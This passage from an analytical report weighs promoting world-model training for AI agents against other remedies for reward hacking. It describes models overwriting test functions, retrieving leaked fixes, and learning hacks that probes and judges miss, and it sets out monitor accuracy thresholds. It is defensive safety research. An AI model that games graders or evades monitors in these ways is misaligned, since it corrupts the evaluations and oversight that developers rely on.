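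In this invented example, cyber capability accounts for most of the harm even though the coding gain is three times as large. Under weights like these, a one-point error in the cyber estimate would matter as much as a 15-point error in the coding estimate, and the cyber effect is the one nobody has measured in a modern agent.

How much a capability gain counts should also depend on the model and who can use it. A small gain could be serious if it let an agent complete an attack it previously couldn't finish, but might matter little in a model that already succeeds every time. If a developer gives defenders early access, the defenders have time to make repairs before attackers can use the same ability. If the developer publishes the model's weights, both sides get access at once, and the developer can't withdraw it later.

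## Would laboratories use these objectives without safety researchers' support?

How much harm a safety researcher can accept from world-model training depends partly on whether laboratories would use it anyway. Meta and Alibaba already use it, and both want more capable models. Other developers have chosen different targets, and it is unclear what the leading closed laboratories do.

### Developers who already train this way

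Meta presents its Code World Model as a route to better code generation. The paper *CWM* argues that a model needs to learn what code does when it runs, not just what it looks like, and that developers typically hadn't tried to teach this before post-training. In *Code World Model*, a talk about the project, Kahn (2025) adds that an agent could imagine the results of its commands and so need fewer real runs. He also hopes predictions will help programmers study distributed systems that are expensive to run. Neither the paper's introduction nor the talk gives reward hacking as a reason for building the model.

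According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), Meta's model was the first open-weight model to train on Python traces at large scale during mid-training. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) soon took up the idea, training a model on plain-language explanations of traces from about 30 million functions and then rewarding it for predicting outputs correctly. As its title suggests, the aim was again to improve coding.

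Alibaba's Qwen team published a broader language world model, *Qwen-AgentWorld*, in June 2026. To collect data, the team ran agents in terminals, in browsers and on Android phones, using physical hosts with Ubuntu, macOS and Android virtual machines. It also used public recordings and recordings left over from its own model development. The team's stated purpose is to advance the state of the art in agent ability, not to save money.

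The team also tested whether learning to predict makes a better agent. It used reinforcement learning to teach a 35-billion-parameter model to predict the next observation, without letting it call any tools. It then gave the model ordinary agent tasks:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
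| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software repair) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| BFCL v4 (calling software functions) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

Several of these gains are larger than those from execution traces, and they would attract any developer of agents. However, the comparison model had no additional reinforcement learning, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from better prediction. Che and colleagues give a reason to doubt that prediction was responsible. On VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks, they trained a model with random rewards and still raised the share of tasks it solved at least once in 64 attempts by 14.3% relative to the untrained model. A developer who takes that result seriously might look for a cheaper way to get the same gains.

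Alibaba also uses its world model as a simulator. The team trained a search agent entirely on invented web pages about fictional worlds. The agent scored 50.3 on a real search benchmark, compared with 45.6 for an agent trained with a live search engine. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) extends this use with a separate agent that consults notes about an environment before simulating the environment's reply. Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *Beyond State Consistency*, want world models for planning and for evaluating agents without running the real environment. These uses would give developers a reason to improve state prediction even if doing so did not improve the predicting model's own conduct.

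The added computation is unlikely to stop laboratories from using these objectives. The loss that Shrivastava and colleagues used at Microsoft added little, and it let their agents match the best results of ordinary reinforcement learning in 1.5 to 2.3 times fewer training steps. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it raised the success rate from 2.7% to 5.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.2% to 10.8% for a 14-billion-parameter one. But when the smaller model had first imitated about 15,000 expert demonstrations, the rate rose only from 7.6% to 7.9%. Leading developers have plenty of demonstrations, so they may gain less than the larger improvements suggest.

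### Where adoption is uncertain

Many developers now include recordings of agents in mid-training, but that doesn't establish that they train state prediction. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes synthetic recordings at this stage. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, lists DeepSeek-V4 and Step 3.5 Flash among models that use agent data, and *MidTool* (2026) adds the GLM models and Tongyi DeepResearch. These descriptions don't specify which parts of a recording the models learn to produce. Next-token training on a whole recording trains the model to predict the environment's replies unless the developer masks them (leaves them out of the loss). Some developers may therefore be training state prediction without calling it that.

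Others have deliberately chosen a different training target. *ZGCM-1* (2026) converted general agent recordings into examples of choosing the next action. *Antares* (2026), which describes models that locate vulnerable code, considered the loss used by Shrivastava and colleagues within months of its publication. It rejected word-for-word prediction because terminal output varies so much between repositories, and instead trained the model's internal representation of each reply. The developers still wanted the model to benefit from terminal feedback, but thought they had a better method.

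Practical advice also conflicts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, tells developers never to train on text that the model didn't write. This is sound advice about reward, since a search engine's reply shouldn't be reinforced as if the agent had chosen it, but the guide applies the rule to fine-tuning as well. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) found that fine-tuning on actions alone made a model worse at predicting terminal replies than it had been before. The model also did worse in later reinforcement learning than one fine-tuned on both actions and replies, and the paper suggests that this lost ability may be part of the reason.

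OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the hardest to judge, because none of these papers establishes whether their leading models learn from a world-model objective, and test scores can't settle it. In the Qwen team's test of predicting environments, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 out of 100, almost level with the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model at 58.7, but general ability could explain that score without any special training. *CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 exactly reproduced only 5.6% of a set of deliberately difficult execution traces, but it could have scored that low even with some special training. The closed laboratories may already use these objectives, or may have tried them and found no benefit.

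### Four kinds of support

Developers can already read about the gains from world-model training in coding and agent tasks, but not about its effect on reward hacking. Publishing measured hack rates would give them that information. A favourable result might persuade another laboratory to adopt the training, so publication carries some risk of advancing capabilities. An unfavourable result would be at least as useful, because developers who already train this way would learn of the problem.

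Safety researchers who recommend the objective endorse it but give developers little new information. The Antares developers learned of Microsoft's loss without a safety researcher's help. A recommendation would matter most in an undecided laboratory, where it might help an internal team get computing time for a trial. Until someone measures hack rates, researchers who recommend the objective would also be telling developers that the training has a safety benefit which nobody has demonstrated.

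**Releasing data or environments** could change what developers can do, depending on what is already public. Gupta and colleagues at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab have released 1.3 million execution traces in 14 languages under a licence that permits commercial use, so another small set would add little. But their release contains 7.4 billion tokens, about 0.5% of the world-model data in Meta's mid-training, so a very large release could still help developers who can't generate their own traces. Recordings of agents are scarcer. The Qwen team found no public dataset that was both broad and large enough, and had to build the infrastructure itself. A safety group that released such recordings would save smaller developers that work, but would help a leading laboratory less, because it has the resources to do the work itself.

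Researchers can also release less. They need only a few hundred tasks with known loopholes to measure hack rates, so they can publish those tasks without publishing a training set of millions of recordings.

Funding the development of world-model training, unlike recommending it, can improve the method itself. If developers already use the method, a recommendation matters less, but funding matters more because they would probably adopt a better version quickly. A grant to compare hack rates wouldn't have this effect unless the researchers also improved the training.

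### An estimate of the acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, gives a rough way to convert a capability gain into time. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI puts the recent rise in the best score at about 15 points a year. Suppose world-model training is worth $g$ points to the leading model, and advocacy has a probability $p$ of causing adoption that would never otherwise happen. The expected acceleration in days is

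$$365 \times p \times \frac{g}{15}.$$

With $g$ at 1.5, adoption is worth a tenth of a year's progress, or 1.2 months. With $p$ at 5%, the expected acceleration is about 1.8 days. Nobody has measured either input, so the table varies both:

| Gain on the index | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 5% | $p$ = 20% | $p$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.1 days | 0.6 days | 2.4 days | 6 days |
| 1.5 points | 0.4 days | 1.8 days | 7 days | 18 days |
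| 5 points | 1.2 days | 6 days | 24 days | 61 days |

If a researcher considers a week or less small, $p$ times $g$ can be up to about 0.29. That limit corresponds to a 19% chance of causing adoption with a gain of 1.5 points, or a 5% chance with a gain of nearly 6 points. Epoch's later estimate of 14 points a year raises the central figure only to 2 days.

The evidence on adoption supports a low value of $p$ for a single recommendation. The value of $g$ is harder to defend. Meta's traces didn't improve software repair, which suggests a small gain, while the Qwen team's results would suggest a larger one if they held for leading models. Developers who have already made most of the available improvements might gain less.

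A coordinated campaign would have a larger effect than one researcher. If ten respected researchers each had an independent 5% chance of causing adoption, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%, and the expected acceleration would be 15 days. Their chances wouldn't be independent in practice, but someone who decides a recommendation is harmless should consider what happens if many colleagues reason the same way.

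Funding needs a separate calculation because a grant can accelerate capabilities without causing anyone to adopt a method. If a grant has a 20% chance of adding one point to a method that the leading laboratories already use, the expected acceleration is about 5 days.

The formula sometimes overstates how much capability advocacy adds. If a laboratory would have adopted the method a year later anyway, advocacy puts it 1.2 months ahead only for that year. If the adopting developer isn't a leader, the best score doesn't change, though the developer gets closer to it. The formula could also understate the gain because it treats it as a single step, and a lead of 1.2 months could grow if better agents speed up AI research. It also counts only general capability, so a researcher who gives cyber capability extra weight would have to add that separately.

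A low value of $p$ also reduces the benefit of recommending the training. If a recommendation has only a 5% chance of changing what a laboratory does, it has at most a 5% chance of reducing reward hacking by getting the laboratory to adopt the training. If laboratories would use the training anyway, safety researchers don't need to worry much about recommending it, but they also have a reason to spend their effort elsewhere.

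### What a safety label could change

Calling the training a safety measure could do harm that the estimate leaves out. If a laboratory listed world-model training among its precautions against reward hacking, a regulator or outside evaluator might credit the laboratory for a capability project it had already planned for commercial reasons. The label could also draw safety researchers away from other work. If two members of a ten-person safety team start working on prediction losses, the team loses a fifth of its capacity for other work.

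Displacing a better remedy may be the largest of these harms. Suppose a recommendation has a 5% chance of persuading a laboratory to put off repairing its graders for six months. The expected delay is 9 days, five times the central estimate of acceleration. These numbers are again invented, and delaying a repair by a day isn't equivalent to accelerating AI by a day. But a researcher could correctly judge the acceleration to be trivial and still do more harm than good by making the recommendation.

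These objections apply mainly to recommending and funding the training. Publishing hack rates could weaken an undeserved claim that the training improves safety, especially if researchers compare models of equal ability and report a null result as prominently as a favourable one.

### Why the developers' calls to slow down matter

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to coordinate on the pace of progress. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, but ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. OpenAI had already paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

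An acceleration of 1.2 months is not negligible if developers will give up two weeks of training for safety, although a pause in one company's training doesn't delay the whole field by the same amount. The central estimate is only two days because it multiplies the 1.2 months by the 5% probability. A researcher who wants to avoid the worst plausible outcome would give more weight to the full 1.2 months.

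The effect also depends on how any slowdown works. If developers agreed to cap capability, a more efficient method might get them to the cap sooner but wouldn't take them past it. If they agreed to limit computing power, better training methods would be one of the main ways to keep advancing. A loss that matches the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning in about half the steps would then partly undo the agreement, and promoting it would be harder to justify than the two-day estimate suggests.

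## Which other methods reduce exploitation, and what do they cost?

Recommending world-model training could displace a better remedy, so it matters how well the alternatives work. Published hack rates exist for several of them. Some penalise or discard hacks during reinforcement learning, some close the loopholes, and others try to prepare the model in advance.

### Penalising and discarding hacks

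*Steering RL Training*, a project from the MATS research programme, trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems. As in Wu and Tang's experiments, the model could overwrite the function that ran the tests. The prompt named this function but didn't mention the loophole.

Before training, the model tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of attempts. In every run, the model found it within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the models hacked on 79% of test problems. On another 14%, they solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the tests.

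The researchers then added a monitor to flag attempts that look like hacks. They either penalized flagged attempts, subtracting as much reward as a correct solution earns, or screened them out of the update. With a perfectly accurate monitor, the penalty cut the hack rate to about 0% and screening cut it to 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that were better at programming than those trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers and remains unexplained.

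Screening probably worked slightly less well because it removed only the attempts whose code failed the real tests. Correct solutions that also overwrote the tests stayed in and earned reward, so overwriting kept becoming more common.

These are best-case results. The perfect monitor ran the real tests, and a developer who has reliable tests could simply use them as the grader. Less accurate monitors gave mixed results over three runs each:

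- With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, one run still learned to hack under the penalty, and the average hack rate was 15%.
- A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, was only 80% accurate but prevented hacking in all three penalty runs. One of the three screening runs learned to hack.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge, was about 50% accurate during training. It caught roughly 85–95% of hacks but also flagged many honest solutions. The penalty still gave some protection, while two of the three screening runs learned to hack.

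Inaccurate monitors also made the models worse at programming by penalizing or discarding good solutions. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening scored 2.3 points higher on honest work than models trained with penalties, but screening gave less protection against exploitation.

The project's third method was inoculation prompting. The developer prompts the model to hack during training and removes that request afterwards, hoping that the model has learned to hack only on request. Some runs ended with low hack rates, but in others the model learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that best prevented hacking also reduced programming performance the most.

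*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, adds a medical conversation task in which the model earns partial reward for flattering agreement. The paper reports that the best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking.

### How accurate a monitor has to be

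*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a follow-up with ten runs per set-up, reports less encouraging results. On the programming task, the model still learned to hack in most runs when a realistic probe or judge set the penalty. Models can learn to write hacks that a monitor misses, so the monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work.

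The two studies may have reached different results on probes because their probes were trained on different data. The first study's probe was trained on examples of the hack in question, while the follow-up's was trained on other material. When the follow-up also trained a probe on hacks from its own programming task, that probe did suppress them. The need for such examples limits the method's usefulness, since a developer who already has them can often fix the loophole instead.

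The follow-up also gives an example of when a penalty should work. A program earns 0.5 points if it compiles and 3 more if it passes the tests. The monitor is right 90% of the time, and a flagged attempt loses 3 points. On average, a hack then earns 0.8 points, and an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns more, about 1.25.

This example can be generalised. Let $s$ be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, $m$ the monitor's accuracy, and $w$ the penalty as a multiple of the reward for passing. If the monitor's errors are random and equally common on hacks and honest attempts, honest work pays better when

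$$w(2m-1) > 1-s.$$

With $s$ at 35% and a penalty equal to the reward, the monitor must be right more than 82.5% of the time. Doubling the penalty lowers the requirement to about 66%. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because the Haiku judge gave some protection despite its low accuracy, and a real monitor may become less accurate as the model changes.

When the follow-up used a penalty that rose with how strongly the probe flagged an answer, up to twice the reward for passing, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

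Better-designed monitors reduced hacking in other settings. The follow-up used more sensitive thresholds and easier training problems, along with a stronger judge or, for probes, screening. On medical conversations, the probe lowered the hack rate by 22.4 points and the judge by 23.2, while reducing performance by at most 1.2 points. On a biography-writing task, where the hack was to invent facts, the judge lowered the rate by 86.2 points but the probe by only 9. The paper concludes that no method fully stopped hacking without affecting performance. That fits the programming results but seems too pessimistic for the medical judge, which reduced hacking to the level seen in training without the flaw, with no measured loss of performance.

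### Monitoring the model as it writes

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads a coding agent's internal states as it writes. The monitor combines these with simple features of the finished files, such as whether the code contains the expected answers. Given one honest attempt and one shortcut at the same problem, it ranks the shortcut as more suspicious about 99.7% of the time. Reading the states requires no extra pass through the language model, and the whole check takes about 8 milliseconds. *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) also bases its remedy on signals from the model's internal representations.

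Jiang and colleagues trained the monitor to detect attempted shortcuts, whether or not they succeeded. This made a large difference when agents could edit their tests. Monitors trained only on successful exploits did little better than chance at detecting attempts, and some did much worse.

The researchers then used a version of the monitor as a penalty while training Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems. The reward was

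$$R - \lambda\psi,$$

where $R$ is 1 if the solution passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is the monitor's suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions were cheats, and only 5–8% of all attempts passed honestly. With $\lambda$ at 2 or 10, cheats fell to 1–5% of passing solutions and honest passes rose to 27–32% of attempts.

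A light penalty was nearly useless. At a $\lambda$ of 0.5, about 81% of passing solutions were still cheats. The monitor gave them an average suspicion score of 0.88, so a typical cheat still earned a reward of 0.56, more than an honest failure.

Under the heavy penalty, honest performance declined as training continued:

| Training steps, $\lambda$ = 10 | Cheats among passing solutions | Honest passes among all attempts |
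|---|---|---|
| 20–120 | 1.5% | 30.8% |
| 140–240 | 0.5% | 24.5% |
| 260–360 | 0.8% | 19.9% |

The last figure comes from nine runs and has a 95% interval of about 12% to 27%, so the size of the decline is uncertain. False alarms probably don't explain the decline, because a closely related version of the monitor deducted only 0.05 points from the average honest pass late in the first 120 steps. In some runs with that version, the model stopped submitting code.

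A developer might avoid much of the decline. With $\lambda$ at 2, honest passes were still at 27.5% over steps 140–240. A much simpler classifier, which used 22 features of the code and tests but none of the model's internal states, kept them at 33.3% over the same period, with cheats at 1.2% of passing solutions. This suggests that a good penalty doesn't always need access to those states. But with a classifier based on the words in the code, cheats returned to 46% of passing solutions in training.

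The starting hack rates in this study are inflated. The prompt told the agent to pass the tests "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" and said that printing the expected outputs would count as success. When Jiang and colleagues removed this permission from a comparable test, shortcuts fell from about 22% of attempts to 0.9%. Not every "honest" pass was correct. Under the stronger penalties, only 16–17% of attempts passed honestly and also passed the hidden tests, up from 3–6% without a penalty.

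### Closing the loopholes

Repairing an environment removes the exploit, so the developer doesn't need to detect it later. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes repairs made while training 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on software, terminal and office tasks. The agents had found copies of the intended solution in places like old project history and software caches. In one early run, they copied leaked code in 12.33% of all attempts to build new features and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned any reward.

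The team removed the leaks it had identified and protected the test files from tampering. It also found that a language-model judge was giving too much credit to office agents that misused their tools. After the team tightened the checks and gave malformed tool calls no reward, training remained stable for the 100 reported steps.

Zhang and colleagues don't report a hack rate after the repairs. One model's average benchmark score rose from 43.6 to 60.1, but that gain reflects their whole training method, so how much of it came from the repairs is unknown. Closing the leaks must have removed a large share of the false rewards in that early run, but any undiscovered leaks would remain.

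An audit by Cursor, a vendor of AI coding tools, shows how much leaks can affect an evaluation. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor used another model to examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successes, Opus had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web, instead of working it out.

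Cursor then deleted each project's history and blocked the internet except for approved package registries. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its private benchmark, but its own model's score dropped the most. Blocking legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, could also explain some of the drops.

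These figures are a problem for the argument that agents cheat because they can't do the work. Opus retrieved the fix in about 55 of every 100 tasks, solved another 32 without retrieving it, and failed 13. In the sealed environment it solved 73, and at least 28 of those must have been tasks where it had previously retrieved the fix, because there were only 45 others. It seems to have taken shortcuts on many tasks it could solve without them, as the Qwen models did when they solved a problem and overwrote the tests anyway. Making such an agent more competent wouldn't necessarily stop it from cheating.

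### Preparing the model in advance

Character training was the least successful of these methods. *It's Just a Small Weapon* trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution that included the rule "Never Game an Evaluation". The training used synthetic documents about the rules, then example answers, and finally reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded the model for following the constitution.

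Reinforcement learning in exploitable coding environments then raised the original gpt-oss-20b's hack rate on impossible programming tasks from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to hack, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution didn't reduce the hacking. They hacked less than the original on simple written tasks unlike the coding environments, so some of the training's effect survived. Character training had little lasting effect on general ability, but monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks, so it could weaken monitoring for a developer who relied on both.

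Cleaning the training data looks more promising than character training or a warning in the prompt, which had only a small effect in Prasad and colleagues' tests. *Countdown-Code* tested four remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model most prone to hacking in that study. All four brought the hack rate below 20%, but only penalties and filtered fine-tuning data preserved honest performance. Filtering out hacked examples before reinforcement learning kept hacking near zero throughout, and the model's honest reward reached about 0.78. The developer needs to filter only once, but must be able to tell which examples are hacks.

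*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a loss that keeps the model's predictions about the words in its prompt close to those of the original model. Hack rates stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. Like a world-model loss, this loss applies to text the model reads, not text it writes. But it keeps the model close to its starting point, while a world-model loss trains it to learn something new, so the result may not carry over to world-model training.

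### Could world-model training complement these methods?

World-model training could lower the accuracy a monitor needs by helping the agent solve more problems honestly. By the rule above, an agent that solves 35% of its problems honestly needs a monitor that is more than 82.5% accurate. If world-model training raised that 35% by 3.2 points, the gain Tang and colleagues found for writing code, the required accuracy would fall only slightly, to 80.9%.

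Experiments with easier problems also suggest that a small gain wouldn't be enough. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, the untrained model solved 20% of the hard training set and 49% of the easy one. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in every run on the hard set and in 60% of runs on the easy set. In comparisons of otherwise similar models, world-model training has never raised honest programming success by close to 29 points, the difference between the two starting success rates.

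World-model training might help more after a developer has repaired an environment. Removing leaked solutions also removes rewards, so more tasks end with every attempt failing. Before training, a model already failed all eight attempts on about 83% of the feature-building tasks that Zhang and colleagues used to test their sampling method. With the prediction loss that Shrivastava and colleagues used, the agent still learns something from such failures. A developer could then use a stricter grader and still have the agent learn from the tasks it fails, although no one has tested how this combination affects hacking.

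The combination could also cause problems. World-model training changes a model's internal states, so a probe trained beforehand might become less accurate. And if a monitor's verdicts appear in the replies that the agent learns to predict, the agent will learn about the monitor as well as the task, so developers should keep those verdicts out of the training text. Researchers could test for these effects by adding a monitor and penalty to half the runs in each arm of the matched comparison.

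### What the other methods add to capability

The alternatives can also speed up AI development, because they make reinforcement learning work better. An agent that earns its reward by overwriting tests learns little about programming, and the computation used to train it is largely wasted. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the penalty at least roughly tripled the share of attempts that were honest and correct. Zhang and colleagues made their repairs to build more capable agents.

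Much of the capability gained by fixing a broken grader is capability the developer would have obtained by using a sound grader from the start, while world-model training can add capability even when the grader is already sound. But for a developer who would otherwise have trained on the broken grader, both methods produce a more capable model, and a safety researcher should count both gains.

Penalties and repairs differ from world-model training mainly in that they act directly on the exploit, and several have large measured effects on hacking. Developers also have a commercial reason to adopt them, since hacked rewards make their models worse. Safety researchers may therefore add less by recommending these methods than by finding loopholes or testing monitors that developers haven't tested.

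The hack rates in the table come from different models and tasks and use different definitions, so they can't be used to rank the methods precisely. "Added capability" means ability beyond what training with a sound grader would have given. The table has no hack rate for world-model training because no direct measurement turned up.

| Method | Effect on hack rate | Effect on honest performance | Added capability |
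|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with a perfect monitor (*Steering RL Training*) | 79% to about 0% | Better than training without the loophole | Some, unexplained |
| Screening with a perfect monitor (*Steering RL Training*) | 79% to 0.9% | Better than training without the loophole | Some, unexplained |
| Inoculation prompting (*Steering RL Training*) | Partial and uneven | Worst with the most protective prompt | None reported |
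| Penalty from internal states (Jiang and colleagues) | 82–91% to 1–5% of passing solutions | Honest passes up from 5–8% to 27–32% of attempts, but 19.9% after longer training under a heavy penalty | Not measured |
| Filtering fine-tuning data (*Countdown-Code*) | Stays near zero | Preserved | None reported |
| Removing leaked solutions (Zhang and colleagues) | 12.33% of attempts before, no figure after | Not measured separately | Not measured separately |
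| Sealing a benchmark (Jain) | 63% of Opus's successes before, no figure after | Opus's score falls from 87.1% to 73.0% | None, since it involves no training |
| Character training (*It's Just a Small Weapon*) | Doesn't prevent hacking | General test scores close to the original model's | None reported |
| World-model training | | −0.2 to 3.7 points in the coding studies compared earlier | The same coding gains, and an unmeasured effect on cyber ability |
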